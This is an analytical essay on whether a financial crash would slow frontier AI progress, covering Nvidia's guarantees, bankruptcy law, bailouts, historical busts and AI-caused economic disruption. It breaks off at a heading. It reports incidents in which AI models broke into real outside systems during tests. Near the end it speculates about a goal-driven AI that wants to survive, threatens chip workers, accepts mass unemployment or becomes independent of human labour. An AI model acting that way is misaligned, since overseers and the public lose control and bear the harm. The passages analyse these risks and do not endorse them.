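Contracts oblige companies to keep paying suppliers for a while after confidence has gone. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* (2026) lists $279 billion of promised purchases from suppliers, up from $119 billion three months earlier, with most of the increase for memory. Nvidia has to pay about $87 billion of this in the year from February 2027 and $88 billion the year after, so memory makers could keep expanding through a slump in 2027.

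Bankruptcy greatly weakens such promises. US law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent. On a lease with 20 years left, the limit is three years' rent, and the landlord may collect only part of that. OpenAI has signed 20-year leases on a campus in Ohio, which helps explain why the project needed a guarantee from Nvidia.

### Nvidia's promises

Nvidia has promised that, until April 2032, it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. The deal is valued at $6.3 billion (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion*, 2025), or about $1.15 billion a year if spread evenly from October 2026. If CoreWeave paid 9.75 percent on all of its $35.6 billion of debt, that yearly amount would cover about a third of the interest.

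Converge Digest's *NVIDIA to buy CoreWeave's unused capacity* reports that CoreWeave must meet delivery and service requirements under the contract. Either company can end the agreement on 30 days' notice after a breach, or if the other enters insolvency proceedings that are not resolved within 90 days. Nvidia's promise may therefore help CoreWeave avoid bankruptcy, but lenders can't rely on it if CoreWeave goes bankrupt anyway.

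Stanciuc reported that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record on 15 October, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the same day that CoreWeave needed no backstop. Huang was not neutral, since Nvidia owns about 10 percent of CoreWeave and sells it chips.

Nvidia's largest promise supports the Ohio campus, which SB Energy will build for OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out what must happen before Nvidia pays:

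1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If that fails, SB Energy tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion in total, and OpenAI owes Nvidia the money.

The guarantee takes effect in phases, depending partly on when buildings are ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first phase to begin after January 2028. The guarantee makes lenders more willing to fund construction now, but it would not compensate them for a half-finished building abandoned in 2027.

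The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for its neocloud customers. Most of the total appears in Nvidia's accounts as $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of agreements with AI cloud companies and $20 billion of data centre leases that it hopes to pass on. Parekh adds more than $7 billion of direct investments. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia can't create money, and it had $56.6 billion of cash and securities in July.

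A rough calculation shows how far Nvidia's sales could fall before these promises became doubtful. In the quarter to July, the company had revenue of $96.2 billion, a gross margin of 75 percent and operating expenses of $8.4 billion. If sales halved for a year and the margin held, it would earn about $92 billion after tax. It would also have to pay for about $39 billion of supplies it no longer needed, leaving $54 billion. If sales fell by two-thirds, nothing would be left. Nvidia would probably have to cut prices too, which would lower its margin, so a smaller fall would be enough to put the promises in doubt.

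Nvidia could therefore keep many of its promises in a moderate slump, though not in a collapse. It would be especially able to do so if it stopped returning money to shareholders, who received nearly $26 billion in that quarter. It is also still making new promises. Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*, reports that Nvidia was in talks to back the data centre company Firmus after its stock market listing failed.

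### Moving compute from customers to research

A lab can replace lost research compute within days by serving fewer customers. Suppose a lab uses 60 percent of its compute for research and 40 percent for customers. Moving half of the customers' share to research would increase research compute by a third. That makes up for about two months of lost growth if compute grows fivefold a year, or more than eight months if it grows 1.5-fold.

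The lab can do this only once, and it may lose revenue. Customers cover about 97 percent of Anthropic's costs, so a 10 percent fall in its third-quarter revenue, with costs unchanged, would have roughly quadrupled its operating loss. OpenAI could cut back its free service and lose less revenue at first, though it would lose some future subscribers.

Whether a crash frees chips for research depends on its cause. If customers leave, researchers can use the chips that served them, provided the lab can still pay for them. In a chip shortage, customers still want the compute, so the lab loses a sale with every chip it moves to research. Some chips are also too scattered for the largest training runs, though they can still run smaller experiments. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that companies tend to put chips for serving customers near cities, to give fast responses, while training can happen far away.

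### Buying bankrupt owners' data centres

When a data centre's owner goes bankrupt, the chips usually keep running. The bitcoin miner Core Scientific operated throughout its 13-month bankruptcy, which began in December 2022, and in 2024 it agreed to host CoreWeave's AI chips at its sites. A frontier lab could buy a bankrupt owner's chips and use them for more demanding work.

Delay quickly reduces the chips' value. The table below assumes that chips last five years and that each year's new chips provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the previous year's, an illustrative rate. It ignores electricity costs.

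| Age of the chips | Share of working life left | Most a buyer should pay, as a share of the original price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 80% | 57% |
| 2 years | 60% | 31% |
| 3 years | 40% | 15% |

A lender that expects to recover 60 percent of the price after two years would get about 30 percent. For a buyer short of compute, the building and its grid connection may be the better bargain, because getting power to a new site can take years.

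### Mergers after a crash

A lab that runs out of money could join a richer company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection and paid the start-up about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Hiring a team takes weeks, but regulators could delay a full takeover for a year or more.

The largest labs would be expensive to own even if bought at a discount. A company that bought OpenAI would take on its leases and its operating losses of about $44 billion a year, roughly a quarter of Alphabet's annual operating cash flow at its third-quarter pace. The buyer would probably close some products and renegotiate the remaining obligations.

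A merger can still make the most capable model arrive sooner. If two labs of equal size pooled their research compute, the combined lab would have twice as much as either had alone, equivalent to about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. In a 2026 chapter, Chatham House expects established companies to benefit from a crash in a similar way, by acquiring infrastructure, intellectual property and talent cheaply. The field's research would become somewhat less varied, and researchers who disliked the new owner might leave.

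### What officials and labs have said about rescue

Public debate about a rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to finance chips. A backstop is a promise to cover losses or buy unsold capacity. Friar soon withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place.

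In 2026 the discussion turned to ownership. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading labs, and *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July, Altman reportedly floated a plan for leading AI companies to give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). By October, Trump was still undecided, telling *TIME* "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

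Shares donated to the government would not pay for any compute. If the government instead bought 5 percent of OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation that the company is seeking, it would pay $62.5 billion, enough to cover about 17 months of operating losses. The same stake would bring in much less after a crash. But a government that already owned shares would have a stronger reason to put in more money later.

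Democrats have tried to rule out a rescue in advance. On 28 October, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a non-binding resolution against bailing out AI companies or the financial institutions that invested in them (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). In November, Senator Schiff argued that investors may be taking risks because they expect a repeat of the 2008 rescue (Schiff, 2026, *No AI company is too big to fail*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a rescue that needs new legislation would face determined opposition.

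Such promises are hard to keep in a panic. The House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion bank rescue on 29 September 2008 and passed a revised version four days later. In March 2023, regulators protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank within a weekend, without a vote in Congress. In August 2025, the government took about 10 percent of Intel without new legislation, paying largely with grants it had already awarded. But in both banking cases officials feared for the whole financial system, and the failure of one lab would not obviously cause the same fear.

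Government orders would be easier to defend politically, but they are small. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. That is about $11 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Chatham House thinks governments might take over some infrastructure spending, which would be a much larger commitment than any US official has made.

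### Whether the supports fail together

Most of these supports depend on demand for AI:

| Support | How quickly it helps | When it is weakest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers' other profits | Months | In a general recession, or when shareholders turn against AI spending |
| Binding contracts | Already in force | When the customer is bankrupt |
| Nvidia's guarantees | After default, reletting and sale | When sales of its chips have collapsed |
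| Compute moved from customers | Days | When the lab needs the revenue |
| Bankrupt owners' data centres | Months to more than a year | When nobody expects to need the chips |
| Mergers | Weeks for staff, a year or more for a company | When possible buyers are in trouble too |
| Government rescue | Days to months | When voters are hostile and the banks are safe |

Counting the supports therefore makes AI progress look more secure than it is. Suppose that three of them each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.8 percent of cases. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI demand collapses, and that each support has a 70 percent chance of failing if it does and a 7.5 percent chance if it doesn't. Each support still has a 20 percent chance of failing overall, but all three fail together in about 7 percent of cases, nearly nine times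 as often. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how much a shared cause can matter.

Van Nieuwerburgh looked at share prices and found signs of a shared cause. Shares in listed data centre landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much. They have also become as sensitive to non-AI shares as to AI shares. A general crash could therefore hurt these landlords even if AI companies were doing well.

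A government rescue is the main exception, because it becomes more likely as the other supports fail. The supports also hold up better in some shocks than others. In a chip shortage, working chips gain value, which protects the lenders who financed them. Owners of buildings without chips, however, may lose tenants. A fall in demand reduces the value of both chips and buildings.

### Telecoms after 2000

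Investment busts often follow new technologies. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a study of 51 innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to bubbles. Most of the bubbles were not calamitous. But AI investment is unusually large. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will be about 2.8 percent of US GDP a year through 2032, compared with 2.4 percent for railways in 1865–1890 and 0.8 percent for telecoms in 1996–2003. The AI figure assumes that builders complete 200 gigawatts of data centres, which they may not do.

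US telecom companies cut their capital spending from well over $100 billion in 2000 to about $60 billion in 2003. By common estimates, less than 5 percent of the fibre they had laid was in use at the low point. Internet traffic still roughly doubled each year, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, because the cables were already in the ground and new owners could sell capacity cheaply. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on undersea cables, sold a majority of its shares to a Singaporean company for $250 million.

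The comparison fails because fibre lasts for decades. Telecom companies could leave a cable unused for five years and then connect it to better equipment, but an AI chip left idle that long would be close to worthless. Only the building and power supply would keep most of their value, and they make up about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus. If AI investment took five years to recover, builders would have to buy nearly all the computing equipment again.

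In another respect, AI is in a better position. Most of the fibre had no users when the bust began, whereas labs in 2026 were paying extra for short-term computing capacity. If a crash began with a shortage of loans, customers would still want the chips it left behind.

### Chip makers in 2008–09

The financial crisis caused a deeper but much shorter fall in spending on chip factories. Sales of chip-making equipment fell from $42.8 billion in 2007 to $29.5 billion in 2008 and $15.9 billion in 2009, then recovered to $39.5 billion in 2010, according to the industry association SEMI. Chip sales fell by only about 9 percent in 2009. Intel announced a $7 billion investment in US factories in February 2009 and released its next generation of processors on schedule the following January.

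A similar fall in purchases of AI chips would do more damage, because AI depends on fast growth. Suppose that sales of 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 were followed by three years with the same proportional changes as chip-making equipment had after 2007:

| Year | New chips, in H100-equivalents | Total at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 23 million | 76 million |
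| 2028 | 12 million | 88 million |
| 2029 | 31 million | 118 million |

If sales had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would have reached 118 million in autumn 2027, so the crash would leave compute 2.2 years behind by the end of 2029. With growth of only 1.5-fold a year, the gap would be 1.8 years. Neither figure accounts for chips wearing out. A slump that ended almost as fast as the one in 2008–09 could therefore still delay compute by about two years.

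Chip makers also recovered quickly because they had many kinds of customer, including buyers of phones and personal computers. Nvidia, by contrast, got $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July from its data centre business. If AI customers stopped buying, Nvidia's other products could not support anything near the current spending on new AI chips.

### AI's own funding collapses

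Funding for AI has collapsed twice. In 1973, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but a few universities. A year later, DARPA, the US defence research agency, cancelled a speech recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University that had cost about $3 million a year. In 1987, the market for computers built to run AI programs, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed under competition from ordinary workstations, and DARPA cut its AI funding again soon afterwards.

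Research continued on a smaller scale. In 1989, after the second collapse had begun, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using methods that later became central to AI. Experiments were cheap enough for a university or a telephone company to fund, and computers kept improving because businesses and households bought them for other purposes. Frontier AI experiments are now expensive, and AI companies themselves pay for much of the progress in the chips they use. However, AI now has many paying customers, which it lacked in the 1970s.

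### The technology slump of 2022

Frontier training continued through the most recent slump, in 2022, when the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 33 percent. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released ChatGPT in November, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars more in the company the following January.

When an investor fails, an AI lab loses a source of future funding but usually keeps the money it has already received. The crypto exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares to other investors, and Anthropic kept the money.

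The 2022 crash is a poor guide to the effects of a crash today because training now costs much more. By Altman's account, GPT-4 cost a little over $100 million to train, which Microsoft could easily afford. OpenAI expected to spend about 500 times as much on compute in 2026, though that figure covers far more than one training run. Even in 2022, the crash affected hyperscalers. After its shares fell 64 percent, Meta cut capital expenditure from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023.

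### Innovation in the Great Depression

The Depression is the best evidence on whether research can survive widespread bank failures. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that US productivity grew unusually fast between 1929 and 1941. The number of scientists and engineers in manufacturers' research laboratories rose from about 11,000 in 1933 to nearly 28,000 in 1940.

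This success hid large differences between companies. In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014), Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas compared companies in US counties where banks were failing with companies elsewhere. Bank distress reduced both the number and the quality of patents, especially among research companies in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was modest because enough research took place in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

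Frontier AI resembles the companies that suffered, since few kinds of research have ever needed so much capital. Hyperscalers with cash are more like the companies in healthier counties. The comparison suggests that a lasting halt is unlikely, but that research would move from borrowers to companies that can fund themselves. It is weaker on timing, because AI equipment needs replacing sooner. A 1930s laboratory could keep a good engineer and the same instruments for ten years, while an AI lab that bought no new chips for five years would have to do its research on worn-out equipment.

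### Who would lead afterwards

In the US, Google DeepMind would probably gain most from a crash caused by nervous lenders, since Alphabet could buy chips and hire staff while its rivals cut back. OpenAI would be the most likely to need a buyer.

Chatham House argued in December 2025 that a crash could help China overtake the US in much of the world. American companies would raise prices, lay off skilled staff and turn to military contracts. Chinese developers would suffer less because they draw on state money as well as private capital and concentrate on cheaper, open models. They could then win customers in poorer countries, which would find it expensive to switch once they had built their public services around Chinese AI.

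This argument is mainly about who sells AI, and it may be right about that, but it is weaker as a forecast of who builds the most capable models. Chatham House assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which would let cheap models catch up with expensive ones. Fast progress in 2026 made that assumption out of date. If frontier models keep improving after a crash, customers with difficult work will still have reason to pay for them.

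China's state funding offers some protection. The 2026 Chatham House chapter estimates that governments provided about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025. But Chinese developers are also exposed to financial markets. Zhipu and MiniMax, two leading Chinese AI start-ups, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Alibaba pays for its models from its retail and cloud businesses. A worldwide crash would make it harder for all three to raise money.

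Chips are the greater obstacle. If the American stock of about 38 million H100-equivalents stopped growing and China's 5 million grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. But Huawei's output of less than a million a year supports growth of under 20 percent, and even at 20 percent China would need about 11 years. Nvidia's sales to China are currently too small to fill the gap. Older Hopper chips shipped there brought in less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July, and Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI chips in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

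A crash could change that by leaving Nvidia with chips it could not sell at home. China could double its stock by buying 5 million H100-equivalents, about 15 percent of estimated world sales in 2026. Nvidia would have a strong financial reason to ask Washington for permission to sell to China, and officials would have to choose between helping a struggling American company and keeping China short of compute. Chatham House expects the US might tighten its export controls instead. American officials have also blocked sales of distressed assets before. In 2003, Hong Kong's Hutchison Whampoa dropped out of the Global Crossing purchase during a US national security review.

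## Allow for disruption that AI itself causes

AI could cause some of the shocks that slow its own development. If AI systems put millions of people out of work, set off a market crash or shut down public services, they would damage the revenue, credit and public consent needed to build better ones. The hopeful conclusion is that serious harm would slow AI progress before the worst harm became possible.

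Economists have made a financial version of this argument. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings pay for some of the investment in automation, so automation can undermine its own financing if it cuts workers' incomes too fast. Sachs and Kotlikoff made a similar point in 2012. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) argues that lost income reduces spending, which lowers company revenue and then investment, and that weaker investment slows innovation. Writing on AI risk includes a physical version of the argument. A post on AI Impacts argues that an AI system that murdered everyone would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and chip factories it needs.

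### The job-loss loop

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes step by step how AI could cause a slump. Citrini wrote it as a memo dated June 2028 and calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

1. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI.
2. Many of those workers take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages there too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver.
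3. Households live on their savings for two or three quarters and then cut back. High earners do most of the spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent.
4. Companies with weaker sales automate more to protect their profits.
5. Software companies lose customers and default on loans from private credit funds, whose money comes partly from life insurers. Lenders then begin to doubt mortgages as well.

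In Citrini Research's scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent. But AI budgets keep growing, so the loop has "no natural brake". Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen 14 percent while its AI budget has quadrupled. If AI stayed at the same share of costs, the company's total costs would have to fall by another three-quarters before its AI budget was back to $5 million.

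AI revenue could also grow for a long time while the economy shrinks. The company in the example pays AI suppliers an extra $15 million for every $30 million it saves in wages. US wages and salaries exceed $12 trillion a year, so replacing 1 percent of them at the same ratio would bring AI suppliers about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue.

The scenario is less convincing about lenders. In it, the software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan from a group that includes Blackstone, Apollo and Blue Owl. These firms also finance computing for Anthropic and Meta, and heavy losses on software loans would leave them with less to lend for data centres. Yet the scenario has hyperscalers still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter. The richest hyperscalers might fund that from their own cash, but neoclouds and developers probably could not, so lenders' losses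 may slow the loop in a way that Citrini Research left out.

### Why companies would keep automating

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies might keep laying people off even after they see that they are destroying their own market. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the job for $30, which saves $70. The worker replaces 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales.

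In an industry of ten equal companies, a company that automates a job bears only a tenth of that loss, or $3.50. It gains by automating more jobs until fitting AI into the next one costs $66.50. The ten companies together would make the most profit if they stopped when that cost reached $35. In the model, they therefore automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would be best for them, even though they can all foresee the damage.

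Better AI widens the gap, because each company also hopes to take sales from its rivals. A tax of $31.50 on each automated job would close the gap in this example. A universal basic income would not change the incentive to automate, but it would give people money to spend, which would protect both the households that AI had harmed and the sales that pay for AI.

A slump could even make companies buy more AI. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from the fact that a company has to pay its staff whether or not customers come, but pays for AI only as it uses it. Take a design studio with these invented figures:

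| | With a full team | Automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI fees, per dollar of sales | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Extra salaries | $1 million | none |
| Profit before other costs, at $6 million of sales | $3.8 million | $3.6 million |
| Profit before other costs, at $4 million of sales | $2.2 million | $2.4 million |

If sales fall from $6 million to $4 million, the studio does better by automating, and its AI bill rises from $1.2 million to $1.6 million. The AI supplier would earn less than before the slump only if the studio's sales fell below $3 million, half their original level.

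Banerjee and Wang model a single region that buys its AI from outside, so their results may not carry over to a whole country. In their model, if all companies keep their teams, the teams' wages keep sales high enough to support them, but if all companies automate, sales stay too low to support a team. Expectations can determine which outcome occurs, so fear of a slump could help cause one.

In both models, companies keep replacing workers with AI while consumers have less to spend. AI suppliers' revenue would stop growing once companies had few jobs left to automate and their sales were still falling. That could limit the growth in compute that frontier progress has relied on.

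### Who would pay for AI as wages fell

Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. They call that point breakaway, and it has a simple condition:

*saving from the income of capital and AI ≥ investment needed to continue automation*

A fall in workers' saving can hold automation back until breakaway, the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for the next round of automation themselves. Breakaway can get closer even if automation lowers total output, as long as enough income moves from workers to these owners.

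The theory includes no estimate of how close the economy is to breakaway, and the evidence from AI's funding in 2026 is mixed. Pension plans and insurers hold much of the debt that finances data centres, so workers' savings clearly matter to that funding. But the largest builders pay for most of their equipment from profits.

Those profits depend on consumers too, because advertisers pay Alphabet to reach people who have money to spend. If Alphabet's costs stayed the same, a 10 percent fall in its search advertising revenue would reduce its profits by about $6.3 billion a quarter, or 12 percent of what it spends on property and equipment. Mass unemployment would therefore threaten even Google DeepMind, the lab that depends least on outside investors.

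### Economists' replies

Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight within days. Flight argues that automation lowers prices or raises profits. Lower prices let people buy more, and owners spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. He adds that democratic governments would respond to mass job losses with new rules and payments. In his view, a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all labour while governments did nothing and companies found little to invest in.

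Flight adds that if output is rising, some kind of spending must be rising too. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the scenario, in which spending on AI rises while consumers cut back, and total output eventually falls.

The cost of compute could protect jobs more directly. If companies automated quickly, compute would become more expensive, and they would keep staff wherever people were cheaper. Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, adds that the compute needed rises with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times as much. But expensive compute also makes data centres more profitable and encourages investors to build them, so it could slow job losses without slowing AI much.

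These replies are reasons to think a severe slump is less likely, and they also weaken the case that AI limits itself. If profits, lower prices and government payments keep people spending, they also keep AI companies' customers in business.

History may still understate the disruption, because AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only so many people at once, so each new layoff lengthens the queue for everyone else. Shortening the transition by 70 percent raises the share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force from 8 to 26 percent, even though AI eventually replaces the same number of jobs. Full adoption would have to raise productivity by 7.2 percent to make up for the harm to welfare.

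### Job losses so far

Measured job losses from AI are far too small to reduce AI funding. In February, Citadel Securities put US unemployment at 4.28 percent and found that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. Those figures predate the strongest models of 2026, so later evidence from jobs exposed to AI is more useful.

Call centres are among the most exposed workplaces. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2 percent a year. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This fits the second step of Citrini Research's loop, though on a much smaller scale. The decline is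 not universal, since the Philippine industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *The Straits Times*.

Job cuts at technology companies are more visible but also small. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite more than 100,000 layoffs in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half the cases. Even if all those workers had been American, they would have held less than 0.1 percent of US jobs. Companies also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

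The wider economy has not followed the scenario either. Citrini Research imagined that by late 2026 investors would expect weak consumption and push the ten-year Treasury yield down from 4.3 percent. Instead, the yield had risen above 5 percent by mid-October, and US output was still growing. Larger losses are still possible in 2027, but at the end of 2026 interest rates are a greater concern for AI funding than unemployment caused by AI.

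### A sudden shock

Job losses would take years to affect AI funding, but a large AI-enabled cyberattack or market failure could frighten investors within days. Even a story can frighten them. *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones share index fell 822 points after Citrini Research published its scenario. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". Investors' fear did not last long enough to slow hyperscalers' spending.

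A real failure could do more damage because many financial companies rely on the same AI suppliers. The ECB examined this in November, and EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the research. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios. A fault in one widely used model, or an attack on one cloud company, could affect many of them at once, even if they use AI for different tasks. The ECB research recommends stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

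If several banks had just failed for the same reason, regulators might go further and restrict the use of that supplier's models. The loss of revenue would grow as more companies use AI. About 20 percent of EU companies used it in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year.

The ECB also warns that markets could fall if news about AI adoption disappoints. AI shares could therefore fall on news that AI does too little to justify its cost, or on news that it does so much damage that customers and governments turn against it.

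A fall in AI shares, whatever its cause, could spread well beyond technology if it forced indebted hedge funds to sell other assets. *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* (Allen, 2025) cites an estimate that hedge funds had borrowed $6.2 trillion. Banks had lent $1.7 trillion, or 13 percent of all their loans, to hedge funds, brokers and other non-bank financial companies. If these borrowers defaulted, banks would have less to lend to data centre builders, including those unconnected to the original failure.

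The intrusions by AI models in summer 2026 were a small test of how investors and officials react to harm done by AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their own models.

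Investors evidently did not abandon Anthropic, which raised money in a record share sale about two months after its last disclosure. Morgan Stanley did not list the intrusions among its reasons for the September fall in AI debt sales. Members of Congress introduced several AI bills that autumn, none of which is law yet. The intrusions may have added to support for the bills, though the timing alone doesn't show it.

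Official concern had not always led to tighter rules before the intrusions either. When the Bank of England warned in July that rapid advances in AI were raising risks to financial stability, it also proposed loosening a limit on bank borrowing, according to *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (Saker-Clark, 2026). That limit was unrelated to AI.

The intrusions are weak evidence of what a disaster would do, because they happened during tests and did not close banks or cut off power. A disaster could push governments to spend more on AI for defence, especially if they blamed it on a foreign state.

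### Whether the brake would work in time

For AI to limit itself, the slowdown has to arrive before dangerous systems do:

*time from first serious harm to dangerous AI > time for funders or officials to react + time for cuts to reach new models*

The last of these can be long, because labs keep training models with compute that others have already paid for. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow in the meantime, at the average pace since 2019 and at the faster pace METR has measured since 2023.

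| Cut | Time to reach new models | Growth if the time horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 131 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A landlord withdraws rented compute | About 1 year | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| Lenders stop funding new buildings | About 2 years | 11-fold | 48-fold |

With elevenfold growth, an AI system that can handle 12-hour tasks would be able to handle tasks of about 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Such projections are rough, but disruption caused by AI would clearly take effect slowly compared with the pace of recent progress.

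A slump caused by job losses would be slower still. In Citrini Research's scenario, about 21 months pass between the first layoffs and the market crash. At the slower pace, the time horizon would grow eightfold in that time. If lenders then stopped funding new buildings, the time horizon would grow another elevenfold before new models fell behind, for a total of nearly 90-fold in under four years.

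A government order could slow AI progress much faster than a loss of funding. Officials with the power to stop a training run or block a release could act right away, whereas a loss of funding would be felt only once labs needed the data centres it had left unfinished. But a government without such powers when disaster struck would need emergency legislation or the labs' cooperation.

Funding cuts would not remove models that already exist. A model that could help someone attack a bank could still do so after its developer went bankrupt, and anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using it. The self-limiting argument is therefore weakest for harms that existing or next-generation models can cause, and stronger for dangers that would arise several years after the first serious disruption.

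### AI systems that still need people

An AI system with goals of its own might avoid causing too much disruption if it understood how much it relied on people. According to the AI Impacts post, chips last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them exists only in the heads of the people who make them. Threatening those workers might not be enough, since they could leave out details without anyone else noticing.

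An AI system's dependence on the human economy might not stop it from disrupting that economy. The system might not care what happens after its present chips wear out. It could also misjudge what it needs, as governments have done when they cut off trade. And it would need only part of the economy, so it could accept mass unemployment as long as people kept running power plants, mines and chip factories. A deep enough slump, though, might bankrupt suppliers that those factories need.

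Many separate AI systems might face the same trap as the ten companies in the example. An AI agent that replaces one office worker does almost no damage to the economy it depends on. Even if all agents would be better off with a stable economy, none would gain much by holding back alone.

Self-sufficient AI would end the need for human labour. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines it as AI joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots that can keep expanding without human work. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could still repair their equipment, run their power plants and mine new materials. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers such AI plausible within five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036.

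After Edhan and Hellman's breakaway, the owners of AI could finance its growth without workers' savings, but they might still need people to maintain the machines. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) points out that in an economy without humans, almost all demand would come from companies' own investment. If consumers mattered this little, mass unemployment would no longer reduce the revenue that pays for AI.

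People could use AI to cause a catastrophe long before AI becomes self-sufficient, and an AI system indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to wait until then. If the worst outcomes did require self-sufficient AI, Cotra's dates would leave some time for a slump to slow AI progress first. A slump that began in 2027 and took four years to slow new models would do so in 2031, at the start of the range. If it began in 2030, the slowdown would come in 2034, when self-sufficient AI might already exist.

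An AI system that wanted to survive would need people less as robots learned to run more factories. Advanced chip making might be the last industry to stop needing them, since even human competitors would need a decade or more to match ASML's machines. Until then, the system could run its existing chips gently to make them last longer, or manage with far fewer than the industry uses today.

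## Judge how far investors and lenders steer the labs

A lab that runs short of money has to slow down, whatever its managers think about safety. Investors steer a lab only if they change its decisions, for example by leading it to test a new model for two weeks instead of two months. A crash could have both effects, because a lab with half the money would do less research and might also rush its next release to bring in revenue.

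Anthropic's search for Gulf money in 2025 is a fairly clear case of a lab changing a choice because it needed funding. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that the region could supply $100 billion or more, and conceded that taking the money would enrich dictators. He wanted it anyway because he thought Anthropic would otherwise struggle to stay at the frontier.

### Who can overrule a safety decision

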